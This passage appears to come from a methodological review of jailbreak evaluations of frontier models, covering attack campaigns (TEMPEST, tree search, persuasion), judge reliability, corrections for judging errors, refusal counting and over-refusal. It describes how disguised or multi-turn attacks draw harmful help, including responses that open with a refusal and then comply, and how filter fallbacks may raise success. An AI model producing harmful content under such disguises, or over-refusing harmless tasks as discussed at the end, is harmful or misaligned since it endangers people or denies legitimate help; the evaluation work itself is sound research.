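Six models gave harmful help on 96% to 100% of the requests, and the other four on 42% to 78%. Young found no relationship between a model's size and its resistance. The version of Kimi K2 that reasons at length before answering gave harmful help on 42% of the requests, compared with 97% for the standard version, and Young presents extended reasoning as a promising defence.

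Some of the 55-point difference may reflect shorter searches against Kimi K2 Thinking. Failed searches should be the longest, because nothing stops them early, and Kimi K2 Thinking had 58 of them, more than any other model. But even if all 2,804 of its queries had gone into those failures, each would have used only about 48, while attempts on the two GPT-OSS models averaged 80, including successes. The searches against Kimi K2 Thinking seem to have ended sooner, perhaps because its responses scored so low that the software dropped most of the conversations.

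### Why the rates differ so much

Several differences in design could explain why TEMPEST succeeded on nearly every request against six models while AI4I's best attack stayed below 9%.

The choice of targets is an obvious possible explanation, since the two studies have no model in common. Young tested ten models, most of them open-weight and none from Anthropic. In that study, the same attack on the same requests produced rates from 42% to 100%, depending only on the target.

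Using conversations probably matters too. In TAP, as Mehrotra and colleagues define it, the attacker uses the results of earlier attempts, but the target receives each prompt with no memory of the previous ones. TEMPEST can begin with a milder prompt and build on what the target has already written. Young cites success rates of 97% to 100% for the original TEMPEST tests on older models, compared with 10% for TAP. However, Mehrotra and colleagues had reported 90% for TAP against GPT-4. The gap between the two TAP figures suggests that settings, requests and judges can matter as much as the choice of attack.

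Young also used a larger attacker model, DeepSeek V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion and 27 billion for AI4I's attackers. Young acknowledges that it may be more capable than the model a typical attacker would use.

Differences in judging explain less of the gap. DeepSeek V3.1 was also Young's main judge and one of the targets, so in that case it attacked and graded itself. When Young compared its verdicts on 500 conversations with those of Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, the two agreed on 78.8%. DeepSeek alone flagged 74 conversations as harmful, and Llama Guard alone flagged 32. A judge that finds too much harm makes an attack look more successful, although Young calls DeepSeek's tendency "conservative" and argues that it strengthens the findings. Still, the net difference is 42 conversations in 500, or about eight percentage points. Loosening AI4I's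 standard would not close the gap either. If every success recorded by the in-loop scorer had counted, TAP's rate against Opus 4.8 would have been about 16%.

The number of queries cannot explain the highest rates. Mistral Large 3 gave harmful help on all 100 requests after 115 queries, so nearly every request succeeded on the first prompt. This result doesn't show how many of the requests the model would have answered without any disguise.

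Running TEMPEST on one of AI4I's targets would distinguish between some of these explanations. Testing Opus 4.8 on Young's 100 requests would take about 8,000 queries to the target if it needed 80 queries per request, as the GPT-OSS models did. Young's whole study took 14 days and cost about $2,400 in model calls.

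## How a response is judged harmful

A campaign's success rate is calculated from the verdicts of automated judges, so the choice of judge can change it a great deal. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, two recent judge models produced attack success rates that differed by about 30% for the same two target models. To make their verdicts more reliable, AI4I added more judges and FAR.AI compared its judge with people.

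### AI4I's two stages

AI4I's in-loop scorer rates each response for harmfulness on a rubric modelled on HarmBench's. After the attack, a panel of five models from five vendors re-examines every response the scorer flagged as a success, and each model votes separately. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* counts an attempt as a jailbreak only if at least four of the five vote "harmful".

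Franco added this second stage because a single judge tends to report too many successes. The panel confirmed between 15.5% of flagged cases (PAIR against Opus 4.8) and 93.8% (TAP against Fable 5.1). Without the panel, PAIR's success rate against Opus 4.8 would have been about 49% instead of 7.66%.

The 93.8% survival share comes from the one campaign in which the attacker model scored the responses itself. That model may have been a better scorer than Qwen3.7 Max, or it may have flagged only the most blatant cases and missed subtler ones, so a high survival share does not prove that the scorer was accurate.

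The five judges also differ in strictness. Across 6,840 flagged cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash voted "harmful" 20.0% of the time and GPT-6 Astra Pro 66.5%.

The gap was wider on AI4I's first panel of three judges, Qwen3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5. Two votes were enough to confirm a jailbreak, and the most permissive judge voted "harmful" in 99% to 100% of cases. Franco writes that this judge effectively decided the vote alone, though one of the other two still had to vote "harmful" as well. The permissive judge was probably Qwen3.7 Max, since it had also been the in-loop scorer for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and was therefore voting on responses it had already flagged.

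Replacing the panel removed 305 of Opus 4.8's 1,620 jailbreaks and 82 of Fable 5's 702. The effect was largest for tree search on child-safety requests to Opus 4.8, where the count fell from 206 to 139. Fable 5's PAIR count rose from 162 to 177, even though the new rule was stricter. The new judges must have found harm in some responses that the old panel had not judged harmful, so the results depend on which models vote as well as on how many must agree.

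### Moving the threshold

The table gives Franco's success rates at every possible threshold, for the 15,652 TAP and PAP attempts on each model.

| Votes required | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 (AI4I's rule) | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
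| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate in every row. Opus 4.8 has the highest when one or two votes are enough, and Fable 5.1 has the highest when three or more are required.

In the table, moving from four votes to five cuts the rate by a factor of 4.2 for Opus 4.8, 3.3 for Fable 5 and only 2.0 for Fable 5.1. This does not support Franco's claim that the factor is similar for every model.

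Most of that drop comes from one judge. Gemini 3.8 Flash voted "harmful" in about 1,370 of the 6,840 cases. In the TAP and PAP attempts, about 990 successes were unanimous and another 1,620 had exactly four votes. Since the unanimous successes account for 990 of Gemini's votes, it voted "harmful" in at most 380 of those 1,620 and was the only judge not to in at least three quarters of them. In practice, AI4I's rule usually means that the other four judges all have to vote "harmful".

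The last row of the table therefore mainly shows how often Gemini agreed with the other judges, which it did for half of Fable 5.1's confirmed jailbreaks but only about a quarter of Opus 4.8's. Fable 5.1's responses may have been more plainly harmful, or Gemini may have reacted to a difference in style between the models. Franco favours the first kind of explanation, pointing out that the ratio of Fable 5.1's rate to Fable 5's grows steadily from 2.2 to 5.0 as the threshold rises, which random judging errors would not produce. But a judge that was consistently more lenient towards one model's style could produce the same pattern.

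### Successes that never reach the panel

The panel can remove false positives, but it cannot find jailbreaks that the scorer missed, because it receives only flagged cases. About 142,000 of the campaign's 148,980 attempts were not flagged. If 1% of those contained a harmful response, the campaign would have missed about 1,400 jailbreaks, compared with the 3,217 it confirmed. The true share could be much lower, since about two thirds of the unflagged attempts used simple static disguises.

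Franco calls the reported rates lower bounds for this reason, which would be correct if the panel never confirmed a harmless response. But false positives raise the rates and misses lower them, and the study has no large human check to show which effect is greater. Franco read a small random sample of unanimous verdicts on Fable 5.1's responses to persuasion and found no systematic over-counting, although about a fifth of those responses opened in a way that looked like a refusal or a warning. However, unanimous verdicts are the most likely to be right, and about three quarters of Opus 4.8's confirmed TAP and PAP jailbreaks had a dissenting vote.

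### FAR.AI's check against human labels

FAR.AI instead had GPT-5.4-mini score each response from 0 to 1 on three questions: how fully it complied with the harmful request, whether it stayed relevant to the attacker's goal, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An attack counted as successful if the response scored at least 0.75 on each of the first two questions and at least 0.5 on the third. Because one model answered all three questions, this design is closer to a single judge with a checklist than to a panel.

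The third question required a list of harmful content for every request. Timm and colleagues collected ten responses per request from a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, discarded those that did not comply, and had the same model extract the key information and sort it into harmful and harmless topics. Only the harmful topics counted. This question had a lower threshold because a response can be dangerous without covering every topic on the list.

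Five members of FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 responses by hand. To count as a jailbreak, a response had to give specific, usable help with the original request. For the more technical requests, it also had to be concrete enough for an expert to check its accuracy. The labellers were not experts in the subjects and did not judge whether the instructions would work.

| | Judge: success | Judge: failure | Total |
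|---|---|---|---|
| People: jailbroken | 188 | 58 | 246 |
| People: not jailbroken | 8 | 346 | 354 |

The judge's verdicts matched human judgments on 534 of the 600 responses (89.0%). Its false positive rate was 2.3% (8 of 354), and its false negative rate was 23.6% (58 of 246). It missed a third of the biology jailbreaks and 11.4% of the cyber jailbreaks. Its false positive rate was highest for chemistry, at 7.6%.

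Timm and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 between two human labellers, based on the fifth of the sample that both labelled. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between the judge and people, calculated from the table above, is about 0.77.

These figures include a second round of labelling. In the first round, the judge's labels differed from the human labels on 84 responses. Reviewers relabelled those 84 without seeing the earlier labels, and their new labels matched the judge's on 18. This lowered the false negative rate from 28.5% to 23.6% and the false positive rate from 2.9% to 2.3%. But the reviewers did not recheck responses where the first labels had matched, so the second round could lower the judge's measured error rates but not raise them.

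### Do the error rates carry over to the whole campaign?

Timm and colleagues sampled the 600 responses differently depending on the model. They took a total of 400 from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, roughly balanced between successes and failures, as labeled by the judge. They drew 100 at random from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, against which attacks rarely succeeded.

Balancing a sample by the judge's verdict distorts both error rates. In the sample of 400, the judge had flagged 194 responses, and people found 188 of them harmful. It had passed the other 206, but people found 58 (28%) of those harmful. In a real campaign, the judge usually passes many more responses than it flags, so its misses should carry more weight.

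Suppose the judge flagged one response in ten from these two models, and was right about flagged and unflagged responses as often as it was in the sample. Out of 1,000 responses, it would correctly flag about 97 harmful ones and miss about 253. Its false negative rate would be 72% instead of 23.6%, and its false positive rate would fall to about 0.5%. The real figures depend on how often the judge flagged responses in the runs that supplied the sample, so the published error rates do not apply to those runs unless they are adjusted for that frequency.

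In the random part of the sample, the labellers initially marked five of GPT-5.5's responses as jailbroken, but the reviewers overturned all five. That left no jailbreaks among the 200 responses from Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which suggests that fewer than about 1.5% of responses in those early runs were harmful. The judge had wrongly flagged two of GPT-5.5's responses. Because this part of the sample contained no true jailbreaks, it cannot be used to estimate how often the judge misses them for either model.

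Timm and colleagues argue that judging errors do not affect their comparison of models. Their evidence supports this for Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for which the judge had similar false negative rates (23.0% and 24.7%). The evidence is weaker for the Claude and GPT models, which have no measured false negative rate. The sample did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.5.

The judge's misses also make FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak much stricter than it looks. If the judge flags 76.4% of harmful responses, an attack that worked on every request would score only 76.4%, barely above the required 75%. In biology, where the judge flagged two thirds, the same attack would score about 67% and fail. FAR.AI's random search found universal jailbreaks in the other four domains on both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none in biology. Better safeguards in biology may explain this,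 or the judge's misses may. The miss rate must vary between attacks, though, because expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on the older Grok 4.3.

### Correcting a rate for judging errors

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how a judge's errors affect a success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags as harmful, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags as harmful.

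Expected ASR = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

The first term counts real successes that the judge catches, and the second counts false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives a correction:

True rate = (observed ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

False alarms distort the measured success rate most when real successes are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 responses are harmful, and the judge has the error rates that FAR.AI published. The judge catches 76 of the 100 harmful responses, but it also flags 2.3% of the 9,900 harmless ones, or about 228. The measured success rate is then 3.0%, three times the true rate, and three quarters of the flagged responses are harmless.

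With these exact error rates, the correction recovers the true rate of 1%, but the error rates are estimates. The 95% confidence interval for FAR.AI's false positive rate runs from 1.1% to 4.4%. At the lower end, the corrected rate would be 2.6%, and at the upper end it would be negative, which is impossible. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore pairs this correction, from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, with a confidence interval that allows for errors in the human-labelled sample.

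*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because TPR and FPR are then close together and the denominator is close to zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor customer transactions, found that its judge recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of failure that people had identified. It concludes that a reported rate of zero from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate unless people have also labelled some cases.

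FAR.AI's false positive rate of 2.3% cannot apply to AI4I's whole procedure. Only 0.04% of static attacks on Fable 5 were confirmed as successful, so at most about 0.04% of the harmless outcomes in those attempts can have been false positives. At a rate of 2.3%, the campaign would have reported more than 1,000 jailbreaks there instead of 17. The static results are weaker evidence about adaptive attacks, which draw out more ambiguous responses and give the scorer several chances to make a mistake. If a scorer had an independent 2.3% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless response, it would raise at least one false alarm in 43% of failed TAP searches that used all 24 queries.

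FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks are much less vulnerable to false positives, because a judge that wrongly flags a few percent of harmless responses will not raise a useless attack's success rate to 75%.

### Equal safety, different scores

A judge's errors cancel out in a comparison of two models only if the judge makes the same errors on both. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical systems, each of which is successfully attacked exactly half the time. The judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the expected success rate based on its labels is 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other.

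The difference comes from the kind of mistake the judge makes. The judge is equally accurate on both systems but flags responses from the second more readily. The formula implies that it catches 76% of harmful responses from the first system and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones. For the second system, the figures are 90% and 30%.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite researchers who found that Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, had an unusual way of responding safely, which both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often mistook for harmful help. The same judges rarely made this mistake with other models. Attacks can also produce garbled or invented answers that a judge mistakes for real instructions.

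Franco argues that because AI4I used the same panel for every model, any remaining bias should move all the rates in the same direction without affecting comparisons. The hypothetical example shows why using the same panel is not enough. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each target model and, where relevant, each attack. FAR.AI did this for four models, with the gaps described above, but AI4I has not done it for any of its three models.

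### Studies of judge reliability

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) gives the harshest assessment. The researchers used five attack methods, including plain prompting, to put 100 HarmBench requests to four open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. An automated judge, StrongREJECT, picked out responses that looked harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these on a five-point scale that counted partial compliance as harmful even if the instructions would not work.

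The paper reports 1,437 harmful responses (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%). The percentages appear to be swapped, because 1,437 is 22% of the total. The paper also says that the number of responses falls as the harmfulness score rises, which fits the counts but not the percentages. If the counts are right, nearly four in five of the successes StrongREJECT reported in this sample were false positives.

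The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset of 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless. On average, the judges scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. The HarmBench classifier, a model trained for this task, correctly judged only about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain prompts.

This does not mean that automated judges are right only half the time across a whole campaign, because the sample left out every response that StrongREJECT rated safe, including the plain refusals that are easiest to judge. The sample also cannot show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed. But AI4I's panel works under similar conditions, since it too receives only responses that another judge has flagged. The main reason to expect better from the panel is that its members are far more capable than the study's judges, which were specialised safety models from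 2024.

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (June 2026), Gao tested the HarmBench classifier and three small general-purpose models on 596 responses, each labeled by three people. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful, and recall is the true positive rate. The last column, calculated from Gao's figures, is the success rate each judge would have reported for the same responses.

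| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |
| Human majority | | | 45% |

Gao used only one dataset and did not tune the instructions for the three general-purpose judges, so the wording may have caused some of their misses. The judges also received only the first 512 tokens of each response (a few hundred words), so they could have missed harmful material further on. None of the three is comparable to the models on AI4I's panel. Still, the results show that a judge with high precision can give an inaccurate success rate. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly always right when it flagged a response, but it missed more than four fifths of the harmful ones.

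Gao suggests multiplying a reported ASR by the judge's precision, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses the same correction. This removes false positives but doesn't account for harmful responses the judge misses. The precision figure must also come from the same campaign, because precision falls when real successes become rarer. The HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless responses in Gao's data. With that error rate and a true success rate of 1%, its precision would drop from 0.835 to about 0.06.

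*Escaping Alignment* (2026) studies an attack that tries thousands of random variations of each prompt. The researchers generated four million responses from a small open-weight model and checked a sample by hand. Only 14% of the jailbreaks reported by one judge, Granite, were harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench classifier and 88% when both judges agreed. On the 20 requests that were hardest to jailbreak, people checked 97 responses that Granite alone had flagged and found two harmful. But requiring both judges to agree would have missed at least 70% of the harmful responses that at least one judge flagged, because the HarmBench classifier caught only 30% of them.

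### How far a panel helps

Stronger judges do much better, at least on some material. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with research misconduct, three people labelled about 1,000 responses. GPT-5.5 agreed with the human majority on 90.8% of them, and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed on 91.5% of those it gave a valid verdict on. Agreement was lowest when the purpose of the prompt was concealed, as it is in many jailbreaks.

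A panel also protects against one unusually lenient judge, the problem seen in PAIR's 15.5% survival share. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) describes panels of judges from several vendors, with a rule such as three votes out of five, as standard practice in credible studies. AI4I's rule of four is stricter.

Extra judges add less when they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, using examples labeled by humans. The models' errors overlapped so much that their nine votes carried about as much information as two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong. Five of the nine models were equivalent to 1.96 independent votes on average,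 so the last four added very little.

Judging harm is a different task, and AI4I's five judges may share fewer errors. But there are signs of shared errors in safety work too. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges were sometimes nearly unanimous about a type of request and still disagreed with people. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) gave two much newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, ten harmful responses that an automated judge had confidently passed as safe. Each model caught only one, and it was the same one, so a panel containing both could still have passed the other nine. These were deliberately difficult cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of nine harmful responses in another group about which the first judge had been unsure.

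AI4I's panel therefore protects well against the errors of any one judge, less well against errors that several judges share, and not at all against successes that the scorer never flagged. Human labels could measure both remaining problems. For tree search on Opus 4.8, for example, people could check random samples of the 667 confirmed jailbreaks and of the roughly 6,600 attempts that the scorer never flagged. If they read 300 of the unflagged attempts and found nothing harmful, the number of missed jailbreaks would probably be below 66, about a tenth of the confirmed total. Each attempt can contain 24 responses or more, so checking those 300 could mean reading over 7,000 responses.

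## What counts as a refusal

A harm judge decides whether a response gives harmful help, which is a separate question from whether the response is a refusal. Researchers use different rules to identify refusals, so one set of responses can have several refusal rates.

### Between refusal and compliance

The clearest responses are explicit refusals, which decline the request and give nothing useful, and full compliance, which gives the attacker what they asked for. Several kinds of response fall between them. An empty response contains no text, often because a filter blocked it. A safe partial answer discusses the subject but leaves out the dangerous details, while an off-topic answer deals with something else. A statement of inability cites a lack of means, such as access to a tool, rather than unwillingness. The most misleading kind starts with a refusal and then gives the harmful content.

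Researchers classify these middle cases differently. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) uses a judge instructed to count a response as a refusal only if it declines and provides none of the requested substance. Partial answers therefore don't count as refusals, and neither do off-topic or garbled ones unless they clearly decline. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) instead counts an answer as a refusal if it stays on topic but omits the specifics someone could act on. In the hypothetical campaign on 100 requests described earlier, 80 attempts ended in a refusal and six ended in remarks about bank fraud too general to help a criminal. The second rule would raise the refusal rate from 80% to 86%.

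*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) also counts "indirect" refusals, in which the model suggests alternatives without answering the question. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biological research prompts, leaves indirect refusals out of its main refusal rate but includes "non-responsive" replies, such as those that are off-topic or cut short for reasons unrelated to safety. The *RefusalBench* website instead adds direct and indirect refusals together.

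### Three refusal rates for the same responses

The table applies three common methods to an invented set of 100 responses. Phrase matching searches for stock phrases such as "I can't help with". The refusal judge is a language model that flags responses that decline or are blank and give nothing useful. The harm judge flags only harmful help, and the researchers count every other response as a refusal.

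| Kind of response | Number | Phrase matching | Refusal judge | Harm judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusal | 50 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Empty or blocked | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Safe partial answer | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Off-topic answer | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Statement of inability | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Refusal followed by harmful content | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Full compliance | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Counted as refusals** | 100 | **54** | **65** | **84** |

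The refusal rate for the same 100 responses is 54%, 65% or 84%, depending on how refusals are counted, although the number of successful attacks is always 16. Phrase matching misses ten refusals with unusual wording and all the blank responses, but it wrongly counts four partial answers that mention something the model "can't" provide. Because its mistakes partly cancel out, its total is only 11 below the refusal judge's, even though the two methods disagree about 39 responses.

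Some studies that use phrase matching count every response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. On this set, that would give a success rate of 46%, nearly three times the true figure. *The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2026) checked such a method against 1,440 hand-labelled responses and found a precision of about 60%, so roughly two in five of the apparent jailbreaks were harmless. Yang attributes the low precision to words such as "illegal" in the models' written reasoning, but those words would make the method mistake harmful responses for refusals, which lowers recall rather than precision.

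### How phrase matching goes wrong

Phrase matching takes almost no compute, even on hundreds of thousands of responses, and anyone can repeat it exactly. But it can either overcount or undercount refusals, so there is no standard correction for its errors.

*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) compared phrase matching with human labels on responses to 50 harmful instructions. The published accuracies imply that people labelled 25 responses as refusals and 25 as compliance. Phrase matching found only nine of the refusals and flagged no compliant responses, so it would have given a refusal rate of 18% instead of 50%. A Llama Guard safety classifier found 21 of the refusals and wrongly flagged three compliant responses, for a rate of 48%.

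*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of how models respond to people who defend computer systems, had the opposite problem. Its patterns counted more responses as refusals than human labelers did, and agreed with the majority human label 80% of the time. The patterns covered ethics disclaimers and misuse warnings as well as statements of refusal, but a response can include a warning and still fully answer the question. The paper calls its refusal rates upper bounds. That is reasonable for its data, but treating pattern-based rates as upper bounds would have been badly wrong for the 50 responses in *Beyond a Single Direction*.

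The position of the refusal phrase in a response also matters. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports a hand check of 67 responses that a filter had flagged as refusals. All 54 with the phrase at the start were refusals, but four of the 13 with the phrase later in the response were substantive answers.

Punctuation can cause errors in pattern matching. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), which repeats an earlier study of moral dilemmas, found that OpenAI's o3 model used curly apostrophes. A pattern that spells "can't" with a straight apostrophe does not match the same word with a curly one, and this problem affected 134 responses until the researchers converted the characters.

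Statements of inability are harder to fix, because they are worded like refusals. *Enmo Safety* (Khan et al., 2026) tested whether added safety instructions improve commercial models. Without them, Claude Haiku 4.5 was counted as refusing none of the harmless prompts in one benchmark but 77.8% of the harmless tool-using tasks in another. The researchers had described the tools in text instead of connecting them, and many of the responses counted as refusals were statements such as "I can't execute tools", which were true and had nothing to do with safety.

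Khan and colleagues compared their refusal detector, which used only the opening of each response, with a judge model. The two agreed on 52.2% of 410 responses in the first round and on 30.6% of those checked in the second, where agreement was barely above chance (kappa = 0.05). The researchers then switched to the judge model for all harmless prompts.

### Refusals that turn into help

Disguising a harmful request can lead a model to reject the request's stated purpose but still provide the content. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, about a fifth of the confirmed Fable 5.1 responses that Franco read opened with refusing, defensive or educational language. One response declined to help with emotional abuse, then listed manipulation tactics as things "to recognise".

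Franco counts these responses as jailbreaks because the attacker gets the content regardless of how the response opens. This seems right when the later material is as specific as a direct answer. It is less clear when the model gives general warning signs, because a list that helps someone recognise abuse is not always a usable plan for committing it. The judges therefore have to read the whole response, and Franco warns against deciding such cases from previews.

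If the same share held for all 597 confirmed persuasion jailbreaks of Fable 5.1, about 120 would open this way. A rule based on openings could miss all of them, which would lower the measured success rate from 7.6% to 6.1%. The figure of 120 is a rough estimate because the sample was small and included only unanimous verdicts.

### AI4I's empty responses

Blank responses have a larger effect on AI4I's comparison. Across tree search and persuasion, Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty response in 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 in 76.4% and Fable 5 in 56.1%. Franco calls attempts with a non-empty response "answered", even if the response is a refusal. A blank response cannot be a jailbreak, so Franco also calculated success rates for answered attempts alone.

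For each attack, the share of attempts the model answered is the success rate per attempt divided by the success rate per answered attempt. For tree search on Opus 4.8, this is 8.52% ÷ 10.13%, or about 84%.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search: success per answered attempt | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Tree search: implied share answered | 84.1% | 51.6% | 72.5% |
| Persuasion: success per answered attempt | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
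| Persuasion: implied share answered | 97.8% | 61.1% | 80.3% |

Both attacks had the same number of attempts, so the average of their two implied shares should equal the overall share for each model. The two figures agree to within 0.3 percentage points.

All three models left more attempts unanswered under tree search than under persuasion, even though tree search sends more prompts and so should have more chances to get at least one response. On Opus 4.8, about 2% of persuasion attempts and about 16% of tree-search attempts went unanswered. The software may have recorded only one response per search, or it may have recorded a blank when the evaluator discarded every candidate prompt and the target received nothing, in which case the blank would not be a refusal. A filter may also have recognised the tree-search prompts more easily. Franco does not explain how a search with some blank and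 some non-blank responses was classified.

### Is Fable 5 more robust, or does it just answer less?

Under tree search, 5.02% of attempts against Fable 5 succeeded, compared with 8.52% against Opus 4.8. Among attempts that the models answered, the two success rates were nearly equal. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage is "largely a refusal-rate advantage".

Answering less often seems to explain most of the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 had answered 84.1% of attempts, as Opus 4.8 did, and kept its success rate of 9.74% among answered attempts, its rate per attempt would have been 8.2%. That would remove about nine tenths of the gap. The same calculation with Fable 5.1's answered share removes only 55% of the gap between the two Fable models. Franco's list of caveats gives the remaining gap between them as "exactly zero", but the success rate among answered attempts is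 9.74% for Fable 5 and 12.07% for Fable 5.1. With thousands of answered attempts on each model, that difference is unlikely to be chance.

For persuasion, the calculation removes only about a tenth of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8. Franco's claim that conditioning "changes nothing" here is slightly too strong. Fable 5's success rate rises from 0.42% to 0.69%, but Fable 5.1's rate is still 14 times as high, down from 18 times.

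A blank response is as much a defence as a written refusal, because the attacker gains nothing from either. The rate per attempt is therefore the better measure of how often an attack on the whole system produces harmful help. The rate per answered attempt doesn't show how robust the model would be without its blanks, because the answered prompts are not a random selection.

Suppose 10 of 100 prompts succeed against an unfiltered model, and a filter is then added that blocks 50 of the 100. If the filter blocks at random, about five successes remain. The success rate per attempt falls to about 5%, while the rate per answered attempt, which excludes blocked prompts, stays at about 10%. If the filter blocks only prompts that the model would have refused anyway, all ten successes remain, and the rate per answered attempt doubles to 20% although the model is no easier to attack. If the filter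 blocks all ten successful prompts, both rates fall to zero.

The tree-search results for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 look like the case of random blocking, but this may be a coincidence because they are different models. Fable 5 itself could be more robust than Opus 4.8, with a filter that mostly blocks prompts the model would have refused anyway. It could also be less robust, with a filter that catches the most dangerous prompts. Either is compatible with success rates of around 10% among answered attempts.

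For the persuasion gap, each model's rate is calculated over the prompts that model answered, although Franco describes the gap as a difference "among prompts they all answered". Based on the implied shares, the requests that all three models answered could make up 39% to 61% of the list under persuasion and 8% to 52% under tree search. AI4I could use its logs to recalculate the rates for only these shared requests. That comparison would be fairer but still imperfect, because the attacker worded the same request differently for different models. Sending all three models one fixed set of persuasion prompts would remove that difference.

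An ordinary user may still get an answer after one model returns a blank response. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers can have the API pass a blocked request to another Claude model, and its examples pass requests from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Under tree search, Opus 4.8 gave harmful help on 11.4% of AI4I's cybersecurity requests, compared with 0.6% for Fable 5. Jailbreaks could therefore succeed more often against a product with this setting than against Fable 5 alone, although the harmful help would come from Opus 4.8, the less capable model.

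### Filter or model?

Anthropic's documentation suggests that most of the Fable models' blank responses came from safety classifiers. When a classifier blocks a request before the model has produced any output, the API returns a normal response with the stop reason "refusal" and no content. *Handle streaming refusals* lists the model's own refusals separately, as ordinary text. *Refusals and fallback* names Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but not Opus 4.8, among the models with these classifiers. Opus 4.8 had by far the fewest blank responses.

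FAR.AI's baseline test, in which Anthropic's API blocked every undisguised request to Fable 5, points the same way.

The documentation does not explain all of the blanks, though. Bricken and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that Fable 5's checks blocked requests in three areas: offensive cybersecurity, biology, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Fable 5 left about 3,800 tree-search attempts unanswered, but AI4I's list has only 725 cybersecurity requests. Even if the API had blocked all of those, they would make up less than a fifth of the blanks, and biology is unlikely to account for most of the rest. *Refusals and fallback* also includes a category for "general harms", so the filters may have covered more subjects than Bricken and colleagues listed. They also say that the model's own refusals carry the "refusal" label, which conflicts with the later account of them as ordinary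 text.

Opus 4.8 also returned blanks, which could have several causes. Streaming classifiers, which can interrupt a response while the model is writing it, apply to Claude models from Claude 4 onwards. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that a model can also end its turn without writing anything, but this typically happens after it has used a tool. AI4I reached all three models through a hosted gateway, an intermediary service that passes requests to the API, and a fault there could look the same in the logs.

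Franco does not report the stop reasons, which would settle much of this. They would also show how many responses a filter had cut off partway, which would be counted as answered if they contained any text.

The source of the blanks affects what AI4I's campaign measured. Franco writes that production safeguards such as output filters "are not modelled". If Anthropic's classifiers produced the blanks, the campaign did include some of those safeguards, and they affected Fable 5 more than Opus 4.8. The rates would then compare models together with their filters, which is useful to someone choosing an API but less useful for judging the models' training.

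### Refusing harmless requests

A filter that blocked everything would score perfectly on a list of harmful requests. To find out whether a model refuses selectively, researchers also need to measure over-refusal, which *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* defines as refusing a harmless task, even one that involves sensitive material. Refusing to translate a threatening letter for the person who received it would be an example.

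The *RefusalBench* website lists nine models that refuse at least 95% of clearly dangerous biology prompts. On harmless prompts, their refusal rates range from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. The benchmark ranks models by Youden's J, which is the refusal rate on prompts a model should refuse minus the rate on harmless ones. Grok 4.20 scores at least 92 points and Kimi K2.6 at most 9, although they would score within five points of each other on a test of dangerous prompts alone.

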